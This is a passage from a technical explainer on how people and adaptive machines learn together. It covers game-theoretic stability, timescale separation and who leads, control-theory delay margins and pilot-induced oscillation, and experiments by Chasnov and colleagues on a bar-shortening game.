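Zero is a strict Nash equilibrium, and the pair settles there when both learn at the same small rate. If the machine learns more than about 2.6 times as fast as the person, the pair spirals away. A very fast machine keeps m close to its best response, −2(h₁ + h₂). When the person raises h₂ by one unit, the direct effect adds 4 to the slope that should push h₂ back. The machine then lowers m by 2, which takes 8 off the same slope, so the person's next correction pushes h₂ further out. The slope for h₁ still pushes it back, but too weakly to compensate. A product team could therefore make a working interface start to swing just by updating its model more often, even if neither party's goals changed.

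Faster learning by one party can help in other games. Chasnov and colleagues simulated a zero-sum game dominated by circling and found that the pair converged fastest when one party learned about 28 times as fast as the other. Because the pair circles, an error in the slow party's action soon becomes an error in the fast party's action, which the fast party quickly removes.

The ratio of learning rates can also decide which equilibrium the pair reaches. In the 2019 convergence paper, two players each choose a point on a circle, wanting to be near a favourite spot but far from each other. The game has two stable Nash equilibria. From the same starting points, players with equal rates reached one equilibrium, but could reach the other when one player learned ten times faster. Changing a learning rate doesn't move the equilibria, because it doesn't change where the slopes are zero, but it can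 change which starting points lead to each one.

People rarely know their slopes exactly. Chasnov and colleagues also proved that learners converge when they estimate their slopes with random error, but the proof requires learning rates that shrink towards zero on a schedule. It is easy to program a machine to do this, but there is no reason to expect it of a person who keeps adapting for as long as the machine does.

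### A stable point at the top of a hill

Two learners can settle at a point where one of them would gain by moving in either direction. In one such game, the person chooses h and the machine chooses m. The person's cost is −½h² + 2hm − (3/2)m², and the machine's cost is the negative of this. The slope of the person's cost in h is −h + 2m and the slope of the machine's cost in m is −2h + 3m, so both are zero when h = m = 0.

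The eigenvalues add up to 3b − a, and their product is ab, which is positive. At small learning rates, the point is therefore stable only if the machine's rate is more than a third of the person's. If both rates are 0.1, the pair's distance from the point eventually shrinks by about 10% per round. If the machine's rate drops to 0.02 while the person's stays at 0.1, the pair spirals outwards and the distance doubles about every 34 rounds.

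Yet with m held at zero, the person's cost is −½h², which is highest at h = 0, so the person has settled at the worst nearby position.

However, any gain the person makes by moving is temporary. If the person moves to h = 0.3, their cost falls from 0 to −0.045, but the machine's best response, m = 0.2, raises it to 0.015. For any h, the machine's best response is m = 2h/3, which makes the person's cost h²/6. This is lowest at h = 0, so the point is the Stackelberg equilibrium in which the person leads, and someone who foresaw the machine's response would choose it. The person in this example has no foresight but ends up at the same place because the machine reverses each gain quickly enough.

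The same thing happens in every zero-sum game with one number per party. At a stable point, at least one party must be in a valley, because otherwise the sum of the eigenvalues could not be positive. If the machine is in the valley and the person is on a hill, the curvature of the person's cost after the machine responds is (ps − qr)/s, which is positive because the point is stable. With more numbers per party, this requires extra conditions, which *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* (2019) sets out for zero-sum games.

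*Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria* (2020) proves more generally that, in a zero-sum game, a Stackelberg equilibrium that meets strict curvature conditions is stable whenever the ratio of the follower's learning speed to the leader's exceeds some finite threshold, which is one third in the example above. Any other fixed point becomes unstable once the ratio is large enough.

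Outside zero-sum games, a stable point on a hill may have no such justification. Suppose the last term of the person's cost changes from −(3/2)m² to −3m², while the machine's cost stays the same. Neither slope changes, because the person's slope measures only the effect of changing h, so the learners still settle at zero. But after the machine's best response, the person's cost is now −½h². If the person moved to h = 1 and waited for the machine to respond, their cost would be −0.5 instead of 0. The learners have settled at a point that is neither a Nash nor a Stackelberg equilibrium, and the person would want to leave it whether or not they anticipate the machine's response.

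Mazumdar and colleagues proved that stable points that are not Nash equilibria exist across whole families of games, zero-sum and otherwise. They attribute these points to the learning algorithm rather than to the parties' goals. At such a point, when each party controls several numbers, every party may be able to improve by changing its own numbers while the others stay fixed.

A real person might not stay on the hilltop for long. The decoder in the muscle-cursor experiment updated about every 20 seconds, so a person had time to try another movement and benefit from it before the machine responded. In the model, such a person learns much faster than the machine, and the hilltop is unstable when the machine learns less than a third as fast as the person. An engineer who suspects that a pair is stuck at such a point could slow the machine down and see whether the person moves away. In a single-number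 game, a pair at a stable strict Nash equilibrium would stay there. With more numbers it might not, so a departure would suggest that the pair had been stuck on a hilltop but wouldn't prove it.

### Changing the update rule

Some researchers have tried to remove the circling and the unwanted stable points by changing how the parties learn. One method, the symplectic gradient adjustment, adds a correction to each party's slope. In the prediction game, the person's slope changes from m to m + h, and the machine's from −h to −h + m. At a learning rate of 0.1, the distance from equilibrium then shrinks by about 9% a round instead of growing by 0.5%. If only the machine makes the correction, the distance shrinks by about 5% a round on average.

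The correction is proportional to the other party's slope, so it vanishes at every fixed point and leaves the equilibrium where it was. This is an advantage over penalising large actions, which usually moves the equilibrium. To calculate its correction, though, the machine needs the slope of the person's cost and the effect of its own action on that slope. The bar-shortening experiments gave participants a known cost, but outside the laboratory a developer would have to infer it from behaviour.

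*A Low-Rank Symplectic Gradient Adjustment Method for Computing Nash Equilibria* (2025) develops a version of symplectic gradient adjustment. Its convergence analysis covers only equilibria in the interior of the allowed actions, which excludes any equilibrium where a person is contracting a muscle as hard as they can.

Mazumdar, Jordan and Sastry (2019), in *On Finding Local Nash Equilibria (and Only Local Nash Equilibria)*, proposed a method called local symplectic surgery. In zero-sum games, the only points that attract it are local Nash equilibria, where neither party can gain by a small move of its own, and it doesn't oscillate near them. They tested it on a toy game and on a small generative adversarial network, in which one network produces fake data and another tries to detect it. *Second-Order Algorithms for Finding Local Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Games* (2024) uses the curvature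 of the cost functions for the same purpose, and also covers games with limits on the parties' joint actions.

These methods suit a programmer who controls both learners, as in an adversarial network. A person won't adopt a prescribed update rule, and most human–machine pairs are not in a zero-sum game. Using such a method on the machine alone may still help, as it does in the prediction game, but the guarantees no longer hold.

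A machine can also use a conjecture about how the person will respond, which it can form without knowing their cost. If it expects the person to lower h by k units for each unit it adds to m, its slope in the prediction game changes from −h to −h + km, which is the adjusted slope when k = 1. Chasnov and colleagues report that such conjectures can stabilise learning and avoid unwanted stable points, whether derived from the game or estimated from data. The estimate is useful only if the person's response stays steady long enough to measure, and the person may be changing it as the machine learns.

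The only information the eigenvalue test needs about the person is how their next correction depends on the two current deviations, which an engineer could try to measure. The person doesn't have to follow a gradient. In the bar-shortening game, a person who anticipates that the machine will copy them has p = 2/3 and q = 2/15 instead of p = 1 and q = −1/3. The fixed point moves from −0.2 to 0.2, and the eigenvalues change from 0.42 and 1.58 to about 0.83 ± 0.32i, so the pair spirals in with a slight overshoot. The participants in Chasnov and colleagues' experiments ended up in different places when the machine learned at different speeds, which two gradient learners could not have done. An engineer who assumed these participants followed the gradient would have tested the stability of the wrong point.

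## Feedback control with a person in the loop

In the cursor example, the person and the machine both correct the current error, but real learners work from older information. People need a few tenths of a second to respond to what they see, and developers retrain a chatbot on judgements of answers from an earlier version. Control theory, the branch of engineering about systems that correct their own errors, explains how a late correction can make an error worse.

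### Correcting an old error

Suppose the target jumps, leaving the cursor 10 millimetres to its right, and both parties respond to the error from one round earlier. If k is their combined rate, a + b, the rule becomes:

next error = current error − k × previous error

A pair with rates of 0.6 each overshoots a little and then settles if both parties see the current error. With the delay, the errors are 10, 10, −2, −14, −11.6, 5.2 and 19.1 millimetres. Nothing changes in the first round because neither party has seen the jump yet. The next correction takes the cursor 2 millimetres past the target, but both parties are still responding to the earlier error of 10, so they push it another 12 millimetres the same way.

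To find the limits, suppose the error changes by a factor z each round. The rule then gives z² = z − k. If k is at most 1/4, z is a real number between 0 and 1, and the error shrinks without overshooting. If k is above 1/4, z is complex and the error oscillates. The size of the swings is multiplied by √k each round, so they shrink if k is below 1 and grow if k is above 1. Without the delay, the error oscillates only if k is above 1 and diverges only if k is above 2.

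| Rates (person, machine) | Fresh information | Information one round old |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.1 | Settles from one side | Settles from one side |
| 0.3, 0.3 | Settles from one side | Overshoots, then settles |
| 0.6, 0.6 | Overshoots, then settles | Diverges |

Longer delays lower the limit on the combined rate further, to 0.62 for two rounds, 0.45 for three and 0.15 for ten.

In preference learning, the error would be the gap between the answers people now want and those the chatbot gives. Users see the current version while developers train on data from an earlier one, so often only the machine's information is old. If that information is one round old, the pair settles as long as the machine's rate is below 1 and the person's is below 2.

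Mixing old and new judgements can work better than using either alone. If the machine responds to the average of the current and previous errors, the pair converges whenever each rate is below 2. This includes rates of 1.1 each, at which the pair diverges if both parties use only new information. When the error swings from side to side, successive errors partly cancel in the average, so the machine adds less to the swing.

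Waiting between corrections also helps. If both parties have information that is one round old but act only every second round, each correction takes effect before they choose the next, and the limit on the combined rate returns to 2.

### Gain and stability margins

Gain is the size of a response relative to whatever prompts it. In the cursor example, each party's gain is its learning rate. A high gain removes errors quickly but makes delay more likely to destabilize the system.

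If a cursor's error swings regularly between left and right, a correction that arrives half a cycle late pushes the cursor to the right when it is already on the right. If the gain around the whole loop is exactly 1 at that frequency, the swing sustains itself, and if the gain is higher, the swing grows. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture therefore recommends a fairly high gain that, as the frequency rises, falls below 1 before the lag reaches half a cycle.

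A stability margin measures how far a loop is from the point where its swings stop dying out. The gain margin is the factor by which the gain could rise before the loop reaches that point. A pair with a combined rate of 0.6 and one round of delay has a gain margin of 1.67, because the limit is 1. The phase margin is the extra lag, as a fraction of a cycle, that would bring the loop to the same point. A loop can perform well in every test and still have such a small margin that a slightly slower network or a more anxious user could cause swings that don't die out.

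### How people adjust to the machine they steer

*Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior* (McRuer and Krendel, 1974) describes tests in which people used a small stick to keep an error on a screen close to zero. When the stick controlled speed, a trained pilot's movements were almost a scaled copy of the error, 0.14 seconds late. When it controlled acceleration, the same pilot responded to how fast the error was changing, and the delay rose to 0.43 seconds. When it controlled position directly, a less practised person responded to the accumulated error, 0.18 seconds late.

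The people behaved differently each time, but each person and machine together behaved in much the same way. This is the crossover model:

speed of the output now = ω × (error τ seconds ago)

Here τ is the total delay and ω, the crossover frequency, measures how strongly the pair corrects errors. If an engineer makes the stick twice as sensitive, a practised operator can keep ω the same by moving it half as far. Oscillations die out if ωτ is below π/2 (about 1.57), and the error settles without oscillating if ωτ is at most about 0.37.

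The crossover model describes a person who has finished learning and doesn't predict how they learned. It also leaves out a small random part of their movements, which McRuer and Krendel call the remnant. The model applies to tasks that need constant correction, but pilots do most of their flying with practised movements that they don't adjust as they go.

### Pilot-induced oscillation

A pilot and an aircraft that are each stable alone can oscillate when combined. In 1960, the pilot of a T-38 trainer switched off a stabilising system that had begun to oscillate by itself, and began correcting the pitch manually. Within about one cycle, the aircraft was pitching hard enough to produce forces of 5 g in each direction, which rose to 8 g, close to its design limits. It oscillated 1.2 times a second until the pilot stopped trying to correct it.

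Engineers call this a pilot-induced oscillation, but the National Research Council's *Aviation Safety and Pilot Control* (1997) argues that the name wrongly blames the pilot. Most severe cases result from flaws in the aircraft's design that mislead the pilot into making the motion worse. Investigators can often find a sequence of actions that would have prevented the oscillation, but a pilot usually can't work it out in time.

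After the Space Shuttle orbiter oscillated on its fifth free-flight landing, Riley and Miller (1980) tested the effect of delay in *Simulator Study of the Effect of Control-System Time Delays*. Two astronauts, two research pilots and an engineer tracked a target aircraft in a simulator, with six one-minute runs at each delay. No oscillations occurred with no added delay or with 125 milliseconds. They began at about 250 milliseconds, roughly the researchers' estimate of the delay in the orbiter's own controls, and generally became more common as the delay grew.

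The crossover model gives a rough explanation. If a pilot has a delay of 0.2 seconds and corrects with ω = 4 per second, the product of the two is 0.8, about half the limit. Another 0.25 seconds of delay raises the product to 1.8, and the loop becomes unstable unless the pilot reduces ω below about 3.5. But pilots tend to correct harder when precision matters most. Riley and Miller brought the target closer during each run to encourage this, and most of the oscillations occurred near the end.

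The engineer's tracking got worse only at a delay of 375 milliseconds, whereas the other four participants' got worse at 250. Riley and Miller attribute this to the engineer's habit of making short, separate movements, which made the delay easier to detect and judge. Someone who corrects this way can see the effect of one movement before making the next, much as the cursor pair benefits from acting every second round.

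Practice also helps prevent oscillation. According to the National Academies, 7 of 15 oscillation incidents in tests of the Saab J-35 in 1960 happened on a pilot's first flight in the aircraft. The immediate remedy was to let go of the controls, which works only because the aircraft is stable without the pilot.

### When the controller adapts as well

An adaptive flight controller can compensate for a damaged wing or an inaccurate model of the aircraft. In the most common design, model reference adaptive control, the controller simulates an aircraft that responds to commands in the desired way. It compares the real aircraft's response with the simulated one and adjusts its weights to reduce the difference. Meanwhile, the pilot compares the real aircraft's response with the target and chooses the commands.

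In *Stability limit of human-in-the-loop model reference adaptive control architectures*, Yucelen, Yildiz and colleagues worked out when this arrangement is stable. They assumed that the operator responds linearly (twice the error produces twice the command), with a constant delay, and never changes strategy. They also assumed that the controller's designers know the form of the uncertainty in the aircraft, but not its size.

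Under these assumptions, the controller's learning can't diverge by itself. The difference between the real aircraft and the reference stays bounded, and so do the errors in the controller's weights. But the pilot's commands also drive the reference, so the reference can go into a growing oscillation that the aircraft follows, even while the controller adapts as intended. Whether this happens depends on the pilot and the reference, not on the controller's learning rate or the size of the uncertainty.

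In simulations of a Boeing 747, one design was stable with a pilot delay of 0.2 seconds and unstable with a delay of 0.5 seconds. Some designs were stable when the underlying controller was forceful or very gentle but unstable in between, and a longer delay widened the unstable range.

For the pair to be stable at every possible delay, the pilot's steady gain, the size of the command eventually produced per unit of constant error, must be below 1. The simulated pair was stable at every delay with gains of 0.5 and 0.95, but not with a gain of 1.05. However, a pilot this cautious would fly poorly. With a gain of 0.5, the aircraft would settle only a third of the way to a new target, and with any gain below 1 it would settle less than halfway.

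Pilots also change strategy. *A Control Theoretical Adaptive Human Pilot Model* (2020) gives the simulated pilot a rule for adapting, proves stability and reports tests in which human operators produced similar responses. *An Adaptive Pilot Model with Reaction Time-Delay* (2022) allows both the pilot and the controller to adapt and includes the pilot's delay. The combination is much harder to analyse, because the simulated pilot has to predict how the controller will have changed by the time a command takes effect.

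### The small-gain condition

Yucelen and colleagues also used the small-gain condition, a stability test that doesn't require knowing the delay. If a disturbance of any frequency is smaller each time it comes back around the loop, the loop is stable. With a loop gain of 0.5, a disturbance of 1 returns as at most 0.5, then at most 0.25, and so on. The original disturbance and all its returns add up to at most 2, even if they all reinforce each other.

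The condition is sufficient because it assumes worst-case timing. This also makes it cautious, since in most feedback loops the returning signal cancels much of the error. One of the simulated 747 designs, with a half-second delay, was stable at a pilot gain of 4 and became unstable only at 5. Trained pilots safely control loops that fit the crossover model every day, but the model fails the condition at any setting because a pair that keeps correcting until the error is gone has a very large gain for slow errors.

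This cautious test suits two learners because it depends only on how large each party's response can be. It therefore still applies when a person changes strategy, provided that the response never exceeds the assumed limit. In the bar-shortening game, the person's best response moves by a third of a unit for each unit the machine moves, and the machine copies the person. A disturbance therefore comes back a third as large, and the two must settle if they repeatedly make best responses. If the person's response were four times as strong, the test could no longer guarantee that they settle.

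### Robots that estimate what a person is trying to do

Besides limiting its gain, a robot that holds a person's arm can estimate how the person responds to errors and plan around that response. The mathematics comes from differential games, in which players act continuously on a shared physical system and each tries to minimise a penalty that accumulates over time.

*Differential game theory for versatile physical human–robot interaction* (Li, Carboni and colleagues, 2019) introduced a controller of this kind. In its reaching task, a person moves a handle on a robot arm towards a goal. The robot uses the difference between the handle's predicted and actual motion to estimate how the person turns errors into force, then calculates its own best strategy. According to *Ask this robot for a helping hand* (Drnach and Ting, 2019), the robot in the experiments helped more when people were too weak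 to finish the movement and began to oppose them as they improved. Li and colleagues used only simulations to test the controller with people whose strategies change slowly or erratically.

The wrist robot in *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance* plans only 1.5 seconds ahead, to match the limited horizon over which people plan. A hundred times a second it does the following:

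1. It looks back over the last quarter of a second and adjusts its estimate of how much the person cares about tracking errors compared with effort.
2. It calculates a Nash equilibrium for the next 1.5 seconds, using that estimate and its own cost.
3. It applies the first command from this plan and starts again.

The robot's cost function includes its own effort and the person's. Raising the parameter λ from 0 toward 1 shifts weight from the robot's effort to the person's, so the robot does more of the work.

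In a first experiment, 10 participants switched between following a moving target and relaxing. The estimated weight on position error reached a plateau within about 15 seconds while they were active and dropped quickly when they relaxed. The algorithm and the person were both adjusting during that time, so the result doesn't show how quickly either would settle alone. Among the 20 people in the later experiments, differences between individuals accounted for about 74% of the variation in the plateaus. Their tracking was no better in the last assisted trial than in the first, but their forces became more closely coordinated with the robot's. The estimated weight can therefore settle in seconds while the coordination of forces keeps changing for much longer.

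Raising λ lowered the participants' effort and left their position errors roughly the same. At λ = 1 the consistent differences between individuals disappeared, as people became more passive and the robot took over. The researchers see these changes as strong evidence that people respond to a partner as game theory predicts, but someone who relaxed whenever the robot did more would produce a similar pattern. The robot, whose own torque was capped at 2 newton metres, also mispredicted people's torque by about 0.3 newton metres on average, mostly by underestimating it.

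The interaction was stable, but the robot's weight on position error was only 30, far below the stability boundary of 25,500 found in simulations. The experiments also included only healthy young adults moving a single joint. Patients with spasticity, whose muscles tighten involuntarily, might respond differently.

A person's strategy is harder to estimate when there is little error to correct. In some earlier controllers of this type, including Li and colleagues', the robot can't identify the person's cost function when there is no error. Planning over a limited horizon avoids this particular problem, but any system that learns how people correct errors still has to observe some errors.

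### From seconds of movement to weeks of retraining

Delay is measured in rounds, so the same calculation applies whether a round lasts a tenth of a second or a month. Suppose developers retrain a model every month on the previous month's data, and users adjust just as slowly. Near the stability limit, the model and users would take about six rounds, or half a year, to complete one oscillation. A two-week product test would appear to show steady improvement or decline, and developers who responded with larger updates would push the system closer to divergence.

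Models of the human operator are harder to apply to chatbot users. Pilots see the error they are trying to remove, and engineers have measured pilots' delays to within hundredths of a second. Chatbot users may have no fixed target, and different users notice changes at different times. Without comparable measurements of these users, an engineer can't simply use the crossover model's stability limit of π/2 to choose a retraining schedule.

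Developers can freeze the model, which is roughly equivalent to a pilot letting go of the controls, and watch whether the swings in user behaviour die out. If they do, the coupling between user and model was probably helping to sustain them. Otherwise, the cause probably lies elsewhere. But an aircraft tends to return to steady flight when the pilot lets go, while users may keep the habits they learned from the last version.

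The small-gain condition may transfer best because it doesn't require a detailed model of the person. Developers would need to estimate how much users' behaviour changes after a known change to the model, and how much retraining changes the model after a known change in behaviour, with both changes measured on consistent scales. If the product of the two responses is safely below 1 for every possible kind of change, delay alone can't make the pair diverge. Checking every kind of change is hard for a chatbot, which can change in far more ways than a cursor.

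## How learning speed and foresight decide who leads

A Stackelberg equilibrium needs a leader and a follower. When a person uses an adaptive interface, or a company retrains a model on its users' behaviour, nobody assigns these roles, but they can depend on how often each party updates. If one party updates so much faster that it has nearly finished responding before the other moves, which is called timescale separation, the slower party can lead.

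Suppose a bank changes its lending rule once a year and applicants adapt within weeks. The bank sees how each rule performs after applicants have adapted and can choose between rules on that basis, while applicants deal with one fixed rule. If the bank instead retrains its rule every night and applicants change their behaviour once a year, the roles reverse. Applicants then experience the rule that their own behaviour produces and can choose how to behave on that basis.

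*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) matches the leader to the slow outer loop of a training procedure and the follower to the fast inner loop. Its examples include fine-tuning language models on human feedback. An engineer who sets the speed of the two loops therefore also decides who can lead.

### A fast decision-maker becomes the follower

Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) formalized and proved this idea in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* In strategic classification, people change measurable facts about themselves to get a better result from a model. For example, a loan applicant might open several credit cards to raise a credit score. Earlier work assumed that people respond instantly, which always makes the decision-maker the leader. Zrnic and colleagues let both sides learn. The slower side updates once per period, and the faster side makes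 a fixed number of updates within each period. The decision-maker knows how often people adapt and chooses whether to be slower or faster than they are.

A decision-maker that updates slowly approaches the Stackelberg equilibrium in which it leads, provided that people make enough fast updates in each period. If the decision-maker is the one updating fast, it approaches the equilibrium in which the people lead.

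The proof assumes that each side has a unique best response, that people adapt on a fixed schedule and that the whole population acts as one player. It also assumes that people are no-regret learners, meaning their average loss approaches that of the best single choice in hindsight. When the decision-maker is fast, this comparison accounts for how the model would respond to each choice. People must therefore learn which behaviour works best after the model has been retrained, which is most of what leading requires.

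A slow decision-maker needs similar knowledge and can get it by experiment. It deploys a slightly altered model, waits for people to respond, measures its loss and adjusts. This can take a long time. Zrnic and colleagues proved a bound on its average excess loss that shrinks with the fourth root of the number of periods, so cutting the bound to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many periods.

### Why both sides can gain from the reversal

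Following is never a disadvantage in a zero-sum game, because the follower sees what the leader has done before choosing. Strategic classification is usually not zero-sum, and both sides can be better off when the people lead.

Zrnic and colleagues show this with linear regression. In a simple version, a decision-maker predicts an outcome by multiplying a feature by a weight w. Before any inflation, the feature has mean 0 and variance 1, and the correct weight is 1. Everyone wants as high a prediction as possible and can inflate their feature by the same amount s, up to 2. Leaving out random noise, the decision-maker's loss is ½(1 − w)² + ½(sw)², and inflation raises each prediction by sw.

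| | Decision-maker leads | People lead |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation s | 2 | 1 |
| Weight w | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Rise in each prediction | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Decision-maker's loss | 0.40 | 0.25 |

When the decision-maker leads, people see a fixed weight and inflate the feature as much as they can, so the decision-maker protects itself by giving the feature little weight. A fast decision-maker instead sets the weight after seeing the amount of inflation, s, at w = 1/(1 + s²). People then gain s/(1 + s²), which is highest at s = 1. If they inflated by 2, the retrained model would give the feature so little weight that they would gain less than at 1. They therefore inflate less than they would against a fixed weight, which makes the feature more useful to the decision-maker.

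Speed produces this result only if people notice what happens after retraining. If they respond only to the weight currently in place, they will inflate by 2 however often the decision-maker retrains, and the weight will settle at 0.2.

They also have to act together. One applicant among thousands barely changes the retrained weight, so each would gain by inflating by 2 while the others stopped at 1. Some groups coordinate, such as ride-sharing drivers who log off together to trigger higher fares, but most people scored by a credit model have no way to coordinate.

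The regression example also depends on the model having no constant term. With a constant term, the decision-maker could subtract the average inflation and predict perfectly regardless of who led. Zrnic and colleagues' second example, logistic regression, is less open to this objection because only people with the unfavourable label can alter their features. In that example, both sides do at least as well when the people lead as when the decision-maker does. In simulations with a manipulation limit of 2, both sides did strictly better with the people leading when 10% or 50% of people had the favourable label. When 90% had it, or when the limit was 1, who led made no difference in the long run.

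In other games, such as the bar-shortening game, each side does better by leading. Both sides therefore have a reason to update slowly so that the other has to follow. Zrnic and colleagues point out that this contest could prevent any interaction.

### Changing the machine's speed with real people

Chasnov and colleagues published three experiments with the bar-shortening game in *Scientific Reports* in 2025. Each had 20 participants, recruited online, and nobody took part in more than one. Participants moved a mouse or a finger across a browser window, where the left edge counted as −1 and the right edge as +1. In the first experiment, the software sometimes swapped left and right between trials so that people couldn't just memorise a good position.

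In that experiment the machine used gradient descent at one of seven learning rates: 0, 0.003, 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 or 1. It updated 60 times a second, and each participant played two 40-second trials at each rate. The predicted hand position is −0.2 at the Nash equilibrium and 0.2 at the Stackelberg equilibrium in which the person leads.

As the machine adapted faster, people moved from the Nash position to the Stackelberg one, and their bars got shorter. The effect sizes in Chasnov and colleagues' 2023 preprint imply an average hand position of about −0.18 at the slowest rate and 0.19 at the fastest. Neither average differed significantly from the value predicted for its rate, and each was far from the value predicted for the other rate.

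The five intermediate learning rates are better evidence about two parties adapting together than the two extremes. At a rate of 0, the machine didn't learn and held its number at −0.2, the Nash value. At a rate of 1, it copied the hand at every update. In both cases the bar's height depended only on the hand, so people only had to find the lowest point of one curve by trial and error. At the five rates in between, the typical position shifted from one prediction towards the other.

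### A fast reply changes the slope a person feels

The result is puzzling because learning rates don't change the fixed points of gradient updates, so two gradient learners would have converged to −0.2 at every speed.

The gradient rule uses the slope of the person's cost with the machine's number held fixed. A participant who saw only the bar could not measure that slope directly. They could move their hand a little, watch the bar and keep the change if the bar got shorter. If the machine changed its number in response while they were watching, the bar showed the combined effect of both changes.

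Suppose the machine completes a fraction f of its response before the person judges the result. The slope the person measures is:

(h − m/3 + 2/15) + f × (7m/15 − h/3 − 22/75)

The first bracket is the direct effect of moving the hand, and the second is the effect of the machine's number on the bar. The pair stop changing when m = h and this total is zero, which gives h = (11f − 5)/(25 + 5f). This equals the Nash value of −0.2 at f = 0 and the Stackelberg value of 0.2 at f = 1.

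Suppose a person judges each movement after a third of a second, long enough for 20 machine updates. This figure is only an illustration, but it shows how the seven rates could spread people out:

| Machine's rate | Share of response completed | Predicted hand position |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | −0.20 |
| 0.003 | 6% | −0.17 |
| 0.01 | 18% | −0.12 |
| 0.03 | 46% | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 88% | 0.16 |
| 0.3 | 99.9% | 0.20 |
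| 1 | 100% | 0.20 |

A person who tests actions in this way can reach the leader's outcome without knowing the machine exists. They don't need to predict the machine's reply because the reply arrives in time to affect what they see. Chasnov and colleagues simulated a person who estimates slopes from small trial movements, and the simulation reproduced the shift from Nash to Stackelberg.

In the middle row, the hand position is 0, which is the machine's optimum. The machine would therefore do best at a moderate learning speed, even though it neither models the person nor plans to steer them. This happens because the machine's optimum lies between the Nash and Stackelberg points in this game, and it may not happen in other games.

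### Showing people the slope directly

If people lead because the machine responds while they try out different actions, showing them how their cost changes with the machine's action held fixed should push them back towards the Nash equilibrium. Isa, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested such a display in *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game*.

In the main game, the person and the machine each controlled two numbers. For both of the person's numbers, the Nash equilibrium was −0.25 and the person-led Stackelberg equilibrium was 0.25. The machine used five learning rates from 0 to 1. One group of 30 people saw a circle whose size showed their current cost. Another group of 30 saw a 7-by-7 grid of dots around the cursor, shaded to show the cost at each nearby position if the machine's numbers stayed the same.

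In the circle group, play again moved from near the Nash equilibrium at slow rates to near the Stackelberg equilibrium at fast ones. The machine's cost was lowest at the middle rate of 0.01, where the typical hand position was close to zero. The machine's optimum was again midway between the two equilibria. Results were similar in games where one party controlled two numbers and the other controlled one.

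The grid group showed the same trend, but their positions were generally closer to the Nash equilibrium. Isa and colleagues suggest that people relied on the grid when the machine was slow, because its predictions came true. When the machine was fast, the dots changed shade as soon as people moved towards the lighter ones, so people may have gone back to watching the colour under the cursor. The grid didn't always help, since the group's costs rose at the middle rate instead of continuing to fall.

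Sampling rate may also explain part of the difference. The software took 60 samples a second in the circle version and 24 in the grid version. If the machine updated once per sample, as the published algorithm suggests, it was 2.5 times slower in the grid version. In the bar-shortening game, under the same assumptions as the table above, slowing a machine with a rate of 0.01 that much would move the person from −0.12 to −0.16 even if the display stayed the same. At a rate of 1, where the difference in timing hardly matters, people with the grid still ended near the Stackelberg point. An experiment that used both displays at the same update frequency would help separate the effects of display and timing.

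### When the machine estimates how people respond

In Chasnov and colleagues' second experiment, the machine estimated how the person responded to it. For 20 seconds it chose its number m by the rule m = Lh, where h was the person's hand position, and for another 20 seconds it used the same rule with a constant added. It estimated the person's response by dividing the change in the typical h by the change in the typical m. It then set L to the best value given that estimate and repeated the process. It started at L = 1, copying the hand, and went through ten pairs of trials.

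The theory predicts that the two response rules will approach consistent conjectures. By the end, neither the person's measured response nor the machine's rule differed significantly from the predicted value. But the preprint's effect sizes imply that the actions were still short of their prediction, with the average hand position moving from about 0.2 to 0.25, roughly two-thirds of the way to the predicted 0.276.

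The machine's cost rose and the person's fell. The machine had some foresight, since it accounted for how the person would respond to a change in its number, but it didn't account for how the person would adapt to the new rule.

### When the machine adjusts its own rule

The machine in the third experiment did allow for this, using a simpler method. It played m = Lh for one 20-second trial and used a slightly different value of L for the next. It then increased L if its own cost was lower with the larger value and reduced L otherwise, by an amount proportional to the difference in cost. The machine compared its own costs after the person had adapted to each rule, without estimating what the person wanted or how they responded.

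The person's best hand position falls from 0.2 at L = 1 to 0.12 at L = 0.77, 0.04 at L = 0.56 and zero, the machine's optimum, at L = 5/11 (about 0.45). At each stage the person makes the bar as short as the current rule allows, but the lowest cost the person can reach rises from 0.080 to 0.096 as the rule changes.

Ten pairs of trials moved people most of the way to the machine's optimum. The preprint's effect sizes imply that the average hand position fell from about 0.17 to 0.04 and that L fell from 1 to about 0.53, still significantly above 5/11. Chasnov and colleagues reported no significant difference between the final hand positions and zero (P = 0.07). However, their test statistic of 2.1 would give a P value of about 0.05 with 20 participants, right at their threshold, so the result is stronger evidence that the machine steered people towards its optimum than that they reached it.

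The machine also brought people to its optimum when it started with L = 0 instead of copying the hand. In another version, 18 people played against machines with nine different optima, and their actions moved towards each optimum. All three experiments gave similar results with more complicated cost functions.

The machine in this experiment responded to every hand movement immediately, so it followed people's individual movements, as the fast machine did in the first experiment. But it led in the choice of rules, because it changed its rule only once every two trials, after people had had time to adapt.

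The second experiment's machine changed its rule just as slowly and ended up worse off. A party that updates slowly can lead only if it also judges its choices by what happens after the other responds. Participants in the first experiment did this without foresight, because the bar reflected the machine's response.

Foresight could have helped the participants in the third experiment. A participant who knew how the machine adjusted its rule could have kept the hand at 0.2 whatever the bar did. With h fixed, the machine's cost is h²(½L² − L + 1), which is lowest at L = 1. The machine would have kept copying the hand, and the person's cost would have stayed at 0.080. This would have required the person to pass up chances to shorten the bar slightly in some trials, although the instructions were to keep it as short as possible.

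Each party could keep reasoning about the other's reasoning indefinitely. Chasnov and colleagues didn't observe this, and suggest that people and machines may both lack the computational resources for it. The participants also had little chance to reason this way, since they saw only the bar, played for a few minutes and had no information about how the machine learned.

### Exploiting a known learning rule

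A party that knows exactly how the other learns can plan many rounds ahead. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) showed that, under mild assumptions, such a planner can always get at least the Stackelberg leader's payoff from a no-regret learner. If the learner has only two actions, the planner can't get more. If the learner has more than two and chooses according to how well each action has done on average, the planner can sometimes exceed that payoff.

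The following game shows how. The planner chooses A or B and the learner chooses X, Y or Z. Each cell gives the planner's payoff and then the learner's, and higher is better:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| B | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

A Stackelberg leader can't average more than 0 here. The planner wants the learner to choose Z while the planner plays B, but a learner who expects B chooses Y. To make Z the learner's best response, the leader must play A at least half the time, which cancels the gain.

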